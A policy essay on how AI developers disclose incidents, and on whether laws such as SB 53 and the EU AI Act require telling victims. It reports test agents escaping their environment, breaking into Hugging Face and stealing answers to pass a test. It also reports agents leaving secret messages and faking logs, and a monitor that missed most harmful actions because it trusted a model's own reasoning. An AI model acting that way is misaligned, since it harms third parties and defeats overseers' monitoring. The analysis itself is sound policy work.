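OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than Anthropic's, because OpenAI would probably have been found out if it had stayed silent. By the time OpenAI connected the breach to its own model, Hugging Face had already announced it, and Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of an OpenAI system among the evidence.

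Some of the later disclosures also came under government pressure. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the full report came out, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI had already promised in July to share further findings, so it would probably have published something anyway, but perhaps not as much. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms four days after President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force. The force says it already had a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers.

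Google's case is the strongest evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure to inform the public. If Irregular's account is right, Google knew about the break-ins for about seven weeks before confirming them, while three of its competitors announced theirs. Google may have immediately told the three affected companies, which most needed to know, and in that case the delay did them no harm. But outsiders could not check whether it had told them. KQED had warned in July that Google and Meta might have had incidents they had not announced, and both soon turned out to have had them.

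The announced cases are also a small part of what developers were investigating. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents in September. Most may have been failed attempts or harmless breaches of a test's rules, but without a breakdown, nobody outside the companies can tell how many affected someone else.

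All the cases in the table come from tests, for which developers and testers keep detailed records. These cases are poor evidence of what a developer would do if an agent working for a paying customer damaged a third party's files. The developer might have fewer records of that work and would also have to consider its customer's privacy and reputation.

### What an independent audit could find

Outsiders can't estimate the number of undisclosed break-ins from the ones developers announced. In its first search, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The rate depends so much on the test that neither figure applies to other developers.

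An auditor could estimate how many incidents a developer's search had missed by running a second search and comparing the results, as capture-recapture studies do with lists of crimes. Anthropic's two searches offer a rough example. The first found three break-ins, and the second found those three and one more:

3 × 4 / 3 = 4 break-ins

This estimate is weak evidence that Anthropic has found them all, because the numbers are tiny and the searches were not independent. Anthropic designed both and knew about all four cases before it ran the second. The estimate also covers only the kind of incident Anthropic was searching for, and the company found the visa forms and the false police tip later.

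AI-based searches can also fail in ways their designers do not expect. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the model that published the harmful program. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. An auditor could plant realistic fake incidents in a developer's records and count how many the search catches with and without the model's reasoning.

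An outside investigation can add a lot to what the public knows about a break-in. METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, when the public had thought there were only one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR was reviewing how the models behaved. To judge voluntary disclosure, an auditor would also need to compare the list of outside systems the models had entered with the notices the developer had sent. The auditor could then publish, without naming any victims, how many affected parties had been notified, how long each had waited and how many notices had left out something important.

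The auditor would also need to speak to staff, because logs can show when an alert went off but not why the people who received it let the test continue. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows employees to share confidential information and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

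Anthropic and OpenAI invited these reviews after disclosing incidents. An audit would probably reveal more at a developer that has disclosed none, since its silence could mean either that its models have stayed within their limits or that nobody has checked. Under a voluntary system, that developer can refuse to be audited.

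## What current AI incident laws require, and who is left uninformed

The main AI incident laws in the United States and the European Union require developers to report to officials, not to the people their systems harm. California's law covers so few events that OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in there, although it did in Europe. A few laws on data, credit, cars and medical devices require someone to contact the people affected, but that is seldom the company that trained the AI model.

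As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, which limits it to the largest models. These developers must report "critical safety incidents". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, lists four kinds:

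1. Somebody steals, alters or gets into a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. This means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
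3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Most financial harm falls outside this list. If an agent emptied a small company's bank account, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer and demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe. Thieves could use stolen weights to do $900 million of damage without the developer having to report it, provided nobody was hurt. The act's whistleblower rules use a wider definition, which includes property damage from stolen weights, to decide which employees they protect.

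A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. It does not have to warn the person in danger, though the police presumably would.

The report only has to include a date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to name anyone who was harmed. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A victim who learns of the harm a year later may find that the relevant logs no longer exist.

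The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a victim can't obtain one through a records request. The legislature said that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the list doesn't include affected parties, so the office has no clear authority to send them a copy. From January 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature an anonymized annual summary.

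Members of the public can also report incidents, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. A travel agency whose customer list was copied by an AI agent could use the portal, but it would first have to find out that an AI agent was responsible.

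The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can seek it, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but faces no fine under the act. If reporting an incident would cost a large developer $2 million, and being caught hiding it would cost the same $2 million plus a $1 million fine, reporting is cheaper only when the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. But a confidential report should usually cost much less than $2 million, because customers and victims never see it.

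### New York and Illinois

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so their definitions leave out the same incidents.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes both the New York and Illinois laws as stronger than California's, but a shorter deadline and larger fines don't affect incidents that nobody has to report.

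### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Arnold and Llerena worked through the definition soon after OpenAI's announcement in July 2026. They ruled out the first three kinds of incident because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining kind, deception by a model, requires three conditions to all hold.

**The model must have deceived its developer to get around its controls.** OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and used stolen answers to complete the test. Arnold and Llerena thought this might count as deception, but the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the task without hiding anything. Evidence published in August makes deception more likely. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

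**The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it.** OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, but the test measured how well they could hack on a specific task. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had designed it to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so they considered this condition arguably met.

**The incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.** They thought this was the hardest condition to satisfy, because a break-in that injured nobody and cost little falls far short of mass injury or $1 billion of damage. The act counts a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk only if it could do harm on that scale. Hundreds of agents had just carried out a cyberattack without such oversight, but they were trying to cheat on a test.

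The act also doesn't specify the baseline for judging whether risk has increased. If the baseline is what the developer already believed, a company that expected its models to be dangerous would have less to report than one that expected them to be safe.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that nobody can tell whether these conditions hold without an investigation, and a report is supposed to give officials the information they need to start one.

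Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their full findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

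That reading of the text is reasonable, but no court has tested it. Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can sue a developer for failing to report, has announced an investigation into the hack.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether developers have had no qualifying incidents or have had some and failed to report them. The first annual summary may at least show how many reports the office has reviewed.

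State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. That bill did not require deception, and it covered a model that acted without a user's request. But the incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm such as mass casualties, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about risk. Reports would have gone to the Attorney General, not to the victim.

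### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had opposed the year before. According to The Next Web, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. These would include conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

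That description fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than the current definition does. It would also fit a break-in at a small travel agency, since it doesn't require an injury, a billion-dollar loss or deception. Compulsory monitoring would also make it harder for a developer to avoid a duty to disclose harm by not looking for it. But the monitoring and security OpenAI was asking for would not by themselves oblige a developer to tell the travel agency anything. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

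Some critics suspected OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, argued that the costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb compliance costs. The objection would be much weaker if the new duties applied only to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

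The request came ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August, and there is no sign that it succeeded. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California did enact two bills on independent AI audits, AB 1405 and SB 813. Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026) reports that legislators at an October hearing were still calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the things California needed to do.

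### The European Union's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act covers far more incidents. DLA Piper (2025) quotes its definition of a serious incident, which includes any death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The definition applies even if the AI system led to the harm only indirectly.

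The definition is also vague. DLA Piper notes that the act leaves many of its terms undefined and that industry has complained about this. A loss of €20,000 could close a small travel agency but barely affect an airline, and the act does not specify whose point of view determines whether harm to property is serious.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. A provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

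The act's original timetable applied these rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. From 26 September to 7 November 2025, it had consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 and a reporting template, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

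Article 55 of the EU AI Act matters more to frontier developers because it covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the act classes as posing "systemic risk". It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the Commission's template for these reports and notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

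A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds specific deadlines. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the act but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did disclose the break-in to the AI Office, so European officials received a report of an American company's attack on a platform based in New York, while California's officials thought the developer did not owe them one.

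The European penalties are much larger than California's $1 million per violation. According to Latham & Watkins, a company that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Neither article requires the provider to tell the person harmed. Someone who suspects a breach of the act can complain to a market surveillance authority, but they have to know or guess that an AI system was involved.

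### Federal demands without legal force

No federal law requires AI developers to report incidents caused by their models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report to the Commerce Department but not to contact victims.

The White House task force's demand in October was much broader because it covered notice to the organisations involved, which would include a travel agency. But the demand was not a law or regulation, and officials stated no penalty for ignoring it. A developer that wants government contracts or political goodwill may still feel it has little choice but to comply.

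The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published that month are explicitly voluntary. They cover control incidents and near-misses, so the Hugging Face break-in would qualify whether or not it counted as catastrophic. They would not help a woman defrauded by a criminal using an AI-generated voice, because her case is misuse rather than a control incident.

One of the practices is to set up a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents to the developer. This would help a company that had found an intruder and traced it to a particular developer, as Hugging Face nearly did, but not a company that hadn't noticed the intrusion. The practices also call for preserving evidence and reconstructing what the agents did, which would partly fill the gap in state law that LaRoche describes. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the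 practices leave victims "dangerously exposed".

SB 53 could give federal guidance some legal force. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as SB 53's. A developer could then choose to follow those standards instead, but would break California law if it failed to meet them. The voluntary practices might qualify if officials decided they were strict enough. Even then, California would adopt their standards for reporting critical safety incidents, but not necessarily their advice to coordinate with affected parties.

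### Laws that do require somebody to tell the people affected

Data breach laws are the most likely to apply when an agent breaks into an outside system, but they put the duty to notify people on the company that holds the data, not on the agent's developer. If an agent copies a travel agency's customer list, the agency has to notify its customers, which it can't do until it discovers the theft. The developer may already know, but these laws were not written for a company whose own software is the intruder. Agent Liability EU, a guide for companies that use AI in Europe, notes that reporting an incident under the AI Act doesn't replace reporting it under data protection law.

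Article 26 of the AI Act also requires deployers, the companies that use high-risk systems, to report serious incidents they identify. They must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This should help with harms that people report only to the company they dealt with. The information still goes to the developer and the regulator, not to the person who complained.

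Deployers that use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people, such as whom to hire, must tell those people that AI is involved. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. A rejected job applicant can use this information to look for a mistake, but the employer doesn't have to tell her if it later discovers that the system misread her application.

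American credit law is similar. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a loan must normally tell the applicant within 30 days and give specific reasons or explain how to get them. This applies whether a person or an AI made the decision. The applicant learns that she was refused and may learn that the lender thought her income was too low, but she won't necessarily learn that an AI system got her income wrong.

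Product safety laws require warnings about defects. An American carmaker that discovers a safety defect, including one in driving software, must notify the cars' owners. The Food and Drug Administration can order the maker of a medical device that poses an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to notify doctors and, in most cases, the patients at risk. That power could cover AI software that reads scans. But the carmaker doesn't have to notify a pedestrian whom one of its cars has hit, and a general-purpose chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose may not count as a medical device.

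The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a general duty of notice for software. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to tell affected users about actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents in their products. If criminals compromised a developer's downloadable coding agent, the developer would have to warn the people using it. But this duty would not cover a travel agency that had never used the agent, even if the agent broke into the agency's systems.

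American courts might recognise a duty to warn in some of the remaining cases. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, describes a duty of reasonable care for anyone whose conduct has created a continuing risk of physical harm. A developer that knew its agent had changed a clinic's dosing records could be liable for keeping quiet while patients took the wrong medicine. The travel agency would have a much weaker claim, because a copied customer list creates no obvious physical danger. In either case, a court would normally consider the duty only after somebody had found out and sued.

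The table compares the AI-specific rules with the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Instrument and status | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Must affected parties be told? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority in an emergency | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | Anonymised annual summary to the governor and legislature from 2027 |
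| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 (enacted) | Same definition as California | State authorities | 72 hours in New York | No | No public disclosure required in New York |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (originally due August 2026; delay to high-risk rules proposed) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most urgent categories | No | Enforcement action, if the authority publishes it |
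| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | No | No publication required |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House bill) | Dangerous capabilities or activity | Commerce Department | 7 days | No | Congress would hear of the most dangerous cases |
| White House demand (no stated penalty) | Incidents involving a developer's models | Entities involved and the public | Immediately | Expected, but not a legal duty | Full disclosure expected |
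| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Control incidents and near-misses | Affected parties, government and the public | No binding deadline | Recommended | Public sharing recommended |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting duties in force) | Actively exploited flaw or severe security incident in a product | Cybersecurity authorities | Early warning within 24 hours | Only the product's users | Only what authorities decide to publish |

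## Whether breach notification can be adapted to harm caused by AI

Lawmakers could adapt breach notification fairly easily to AI agents that break into other people's computers, but much less easily to most other harm caused by AI. Breach laws bind whoever holds the data, usually a company that the thief has harmed too. A law on AI harm would bind the company whose system did the damage or helped somebody else do it, so notifying victims would come close to admitting fault. The developer may also have no customer list to identify them, only the internet address of a computer its agent entered.

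Breach laws also don't require proof that a breach caused harm. A company must give notice because an unauthorised person got the data, whether or not anyone has misused it. If a retailer first had to show that a particular theft had led to a particular fraud, it would send hardly any notices. Developers would need that kind of proof under a law requiring notice of "harm caused by AI", but not under one requiring notice whenever an agent entered a system without permission.

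### Suppliers and carmakers

The GDPR, HIPAA and California's breach law make suppliers tell their business customers about breaches. The same duty suits a developer that sells its model to other companies. If the developer finds that the model has been misreading a type of scan, it can tell the hospitals that use it, and they know which patients to call back. But the duty wouldn't help a travel agency if a developer's test agent broke into its systems, because the agency has no contract with the developer. There is also little evidence on how well suppliers' duties work. Each extra company in the chain can add delay, as may have happened after the attack on Change Healthcare, a supplier to hospitals and insurers.

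Recall notices are closer to the AI case in one respect, because the carmaker's own product is at fault. An American carmaker must notify owners of a safety defect, tell the federal road safety regulator and fix the cars free of charge. These duties apply even if the defect hasn't injured anybody. The carmaker can find owners through state registration records, though many never take the car in for the free repair.

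A developer could send similar notices about a flaw that affects many users in the same way, but it may not be able to offer a repair. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim point out that developers can't easily fix safety failures in the model itself, because the failures are probabilistic. A model might give a wrong answer once in a thousand times, and retraining might make the error rarer without eliminating it.

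Carmakers have also exploited vague rules. When the regulator did not specify which documents about defects they had to hand over, they denied that defects existed and gave misleading answers, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. One carmaker later recalled cars for the problems the regulator had identified.

### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

The disclosure of medical errors is the closest model. A hospital that gives a patient the wrong drug has done the harm itself, may be the only party that knows, and has good reason to fear a lawsuit.

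In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation when its own investigation found that an error had harmed a patient. If it found no error, it explained why and defended itself against any claim. Before then, it had usually handed claims to defence lawyers. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims from before and after the change.

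| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Of these, claims that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Of these, claims that did not | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospital's revenue. Only the fall in lawsuits was statistically significant, so the smaller fall in other claims may be due to chance.

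These results show that a hospital can admit its mistakes without a large increase in lawsuits, but not that admitting them caused the improvement. Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study. The hospital also owned its insurer and often accepted legal responsibility itself, which made it easier to settle. The lower costs don't show that patients did better, either. Payments to patients fell too, by 59%, perhaps because the hospital injured fewer people, or because patients accepted less.

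The study does not show how disclosure affects people who suspected nothing, which is the question that matters most for AI. The hospital did not record which claims began with its own disclosure and which came from patients who already suspected a mistake. An honest explanation may persuade a suspicious patient not to sue, but telling a patient who suspected nothing could prompt a claim that would not otherwise have been made. The travel agency also suspects nothing, so Michigan's experience may make disclosure look cheaper than it would be for a developer.

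*Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) reports that later programmes at other hospitals had similar results, with no dramatic rise in liability and sometimes a significant fall. It adds that few organisations run such programmes reliably. The programmes also offer patients money, so a developer that sent only a notice might face the lawsuits without earning the goodwill.

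England and the Australian state of Victoria have gone further and made disclosure a legal duty. Australia and Britain first tried voluntary frameworks, which made limited progress, according to *A Mixed Methods Evaluation of the Statutory Duty of Candour*. Barriers included fear of legal consequences and the lack of any requirement to disclose. England's law took effect in 2014, after an inquiry into failures at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* explains that it binds organisations rather than individual staff and covers moderate harm as well as death and serious injury. Under Victoria's law, which followed in 2022, health services must give the patient a written account of the facts, an apology and a description of what they are doing to prevent a repeat.

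Hospital staff in Victoria think the statutory duty of candour has helped somewhat. Harrison, Adams and colleagues surveyed 170 of them for *Benefits and challenges of implementing statutory duty of candour in Victoria, Australia* (2025). Of those who answered each question, 53% said their organisation had become more accountable to patients, and 39% said it managed incidents better. Staff complained that the threshold for disclosure was open to interpretation, the deadlines were rigid and the paperwork was legalistic.

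Patients are less positive. Adams, Bowditch and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Statutory Duty of Candour*, heard from 34 people who had experienced a safety incident. Half said staff had not been open about it, and 21 had noticed the incident before anyone else did. Only eight of the 31 who rated their meeting with staff were satisfied. The sample is small, people with complaints may have been keener to take part, and some of the incidents were probably too minor for the law to apply. Several participants doubted the value of a legally required apology. A law on AI harm should probably require developers to state the facts but let them decide whether to apologise.

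### Four cases

A notice is useful only if the developer can find out what happened, connect it to its own system, work out whom to tell and give that person something to act on. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of harm.

| Case | Can the developer know? | Can it show that its system was responsible? | Can it identify who was affected? | Is there useful advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
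| An agent enters a stranger's system | Usually, if it searches its records | Usually | Often, though sometimes it has only an internet address | Yes: change passwords, check files |
| Criminals use a model for extortion | Sometimes | Partly, because it sees only part of the attack | Often the organisation, seldom the people in the stolen files | Yes, especially before the ransom demand |
| A chatbot user comes to harm | Often not, because the harm happens elsewhere | Seldom | Yes, if the user has an account | Sometimes, if the notice arrives in time |
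| A biased system rejects many applicants | Only with data from the company using it | For the group, but not for one person | No, but the company using it can | Yes, if applicants can still ask for a review |

### Break-ins by agents and criminals

The break-ins of 2026 show that breach notification can work when an agent enters a stranger's system. The developer's logs contain the agent's commands, so the developer can often see which files the agent copied. It can usually trace a web address to a business. If it has only the address of a rented server, it can ask the hosting company to pass on a message. The developer knows less about agents that work for paying customers, because some contracts prevent it from keeping records of that work. In those cases only the customer can find out what the agent did.

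Anthropic's accounts of criminal misuse differ on whether it told the victims. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent helped choose which files to steal and used stolen financial records to calculate ransoms. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) puts the ransom demands at $75,000 to $500,000 and describes "profit plans" that included blackmailing individuals named in the stolen files.

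Anthropic said it had banned the accounts and shared technical details with authorities and "key partners". Neither publication mentions Anthropic telling the 17 organisations. The authorities may have told them. Any organisation that received a ransom note already knew about the attack, but an individual donor whom the criminal was thinking of blackmailing probably did not.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) did mention telling those affected. It describes an operation in which a group that Anthropic identifies as Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code against about 30 targets and got into a few of them. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic "notified affected entities as appropriate", which could mean all the targets or only the few that the group entered. These victims needed the warning more than most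 victims of extortion do, because spies don't send a ransom note that reveals the breach.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company engaged authorities, industry partners and victims after suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used Claude in their attacks. In one attack, the affiliates broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An AI developer can warn the software company, but the customers then depend on that company to warn them, and the people in the customers' databases depend on the customers for a warning.

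A developer's records can also be incomplete or wrong. Anthropic can see what attackers do with Claude but not with other tools. During the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes made up passwords or labeled public information as secret. A developer that relied on such output might lead a company to investigate a theft that never happened.

Attackers may also use someone else's account. Anthropic describes a political hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on access keys stolen from its customers. The owner of a stolen key looks like the attacker in the records, but is another victim who needs to be notified.

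### Chatbot users and rejected applicants

Suppose a chatbot has been telling people that the safe daily dose of a painkiller is twice the real limit. The developer discovers the error, searches for the wrong answer and finds it in conversations from 900 accounts. It can't tell who took the tablets, but it can send all 900 users the correct dose and advise anyone who has taken more to call a doctor. As with a car recall, the fault is reason enough for the notice, whether or not anyone is known to have been injured.

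Notification works for errors that a developer can describe precisely enough to search for, but it works badly when long conversations with a chatbot have made a user's delusions worse. The developer may not recognise the harm, and an automated message might distress the user further. If the user has died, the developer probably doesn't know whom to contact.

In these cases, giving users and their families a way to complain and to obtain the conversations may be more useful. Wei and Heim found that some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that some existing forms have no question about what harm occurred. China already requires companies to provide such channels.

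Bias is different because it may be provable for a group but not for any one person. Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, and it selects 400 of the men and 300 of the women for interviews. The bias probably cost about 100 women an interview, but nobody can tell which of the 700 rejected women they are. Each of the 700 has about a one in seven chance of being among them.

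The employer could write to all 700 and offer to have a person review their applications. There is a precedent in hospitals for telling a whole group. According to *Patients at the centre after a health care incident*, the US Veterans Health Administration must disclose adverse events that affect large numbers of patients, partly so that those patients can do what is needed for their health.

The employer would have to send the letters, because the developer has no list of applicants. But the developer may be the first to notice the bias if several employers complain about the same tool. It should then have to tell every employer that uses the tool. Delay could make American job applicants miss the deadline, usually 180 or 300 days, for filing a complaint with the federal agency that handles employment discrimination.

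### Causation, privacy and blame

Definitions of an AI incident differ on how closely the system must be connected to the harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote an early definition that covers situations in which AI systems caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. The AI Incident Database now requires only that an AI system be "implicated" in an alleged harm, and the EU AI Act covers harm to which a system "directly or indirectly leads". A loose definition suits a database, where a doubtful entry does little damage. In a law with fines, it would leave developers unsure which harms were covered. For example, it is unclear whether a chatbot is implicated in a fraud if the fraudster used it to correct the grammar in one of 50 emails.

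A law can avoid most of this difficulty by requiring notice when a system does certain things, such as entering a computer or giving an answer known to be wrong. The recipient, or later a court, can work out what harm followed. But developers would then send some notices about events that harmed nobody.

Privacy is a harder problem because a developer has to examine what its users do to find misuse. A duty to notify victims could lead it to scan more conversations and keep them longer. Everyone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a divorce would lose some privacy so that the developer could warn a few victims of crime. Lawmakers could limit the search to records of what agents did on outside computers, and require notice of other misuse only if the developer had already found it. That would miss some crimes that people plan in conversation. The notice also wouldn't need to name the customer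 using the agent, although the victim might guess.

A notification duty could cover companies that host open-weight models for customers, but not criminals who run the models on their own machines. Developers that keep records would therefore carry a burden that others avoid. This is a reason to keep that burden small, but a developer that knows about a break-in at a travel agency should still tell the agency. Officials who count notices should also remember that the number could fall only because criminals had switched to models nobody monitors.

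When a developer and a deployer are both involved, each may expect the other to notify the victim. *Whose Risks Count?* distinguishes between harm from a system's intended use, including harm from its errors and bias, and harm from misuse by a deployer, a user or an outsider. The distinction helps to allocate blame, but classifying a case may take an investigation, and the victim needs the warning sooner. A better rule would make the first company with good evidence of harm responsible for the notice until another company confirms that it has sent one.

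An official clearing house could help when the company can't find the victim. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of environmental damage, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the right agency. A similar office could take a notice that identifies the victim only by an internet address and find out who runs the computer.

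Developers will also worry that a notice could become evidence against them. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. A law could bar victims from using the notice itself to prove fault but still let courts obtain the developer's logs. This would protect developers only a little, because victims would learn from the notice that there are logs to ask for.

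### A narrow duty to notify

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that a reporting duty is unenforceable in practice unless it specifies a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. The draft below specifies all four, along with the other parts of a disclosure duty.

| Part of the duty | Draft rule |
|---|---|
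| Who must disclose | Frontier developers, for agents they test, use themselves or host for customers |
| Trigger | Reasonable belief that an agent entered an outside system without permission, whether or not a person directed it |
| Deadline | 72 hours for a first notice and 30 days for a full one |
| Recipient | Whoever runs the system, with a copy to a government office, which forwards the notice if the developer can't identify them |
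| Content | Dates, what the agent did, which files and passwords it reached, how to check for damage, and a named contact |
| Penalty | Up to $10 million for each affected party the developer fails to notify |
| Protection for the discloser | Courts can't treat the notice as proof of fault, but can still obtain the logs |

Developers would also have to search their agents' records every week and let an auditor test the search. The search requirement probably matters more than the size of the fine. If disclosing a break-in costs $2 million, and a developer caught concealing it pays that cost plus a $10 million fine, disclosure is cheaper only when the chance of discovery is above one in six. For a quiet break-in at a small business, the chance may be far lower unless an auditor is checking.

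The draft has no exemption for break-ins that the developer considers harmless. Wei and Heim cite Aniket Kesari's finding that when state breach laws exempted encrypted data, companies did not report thefts in which the criminals also took the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

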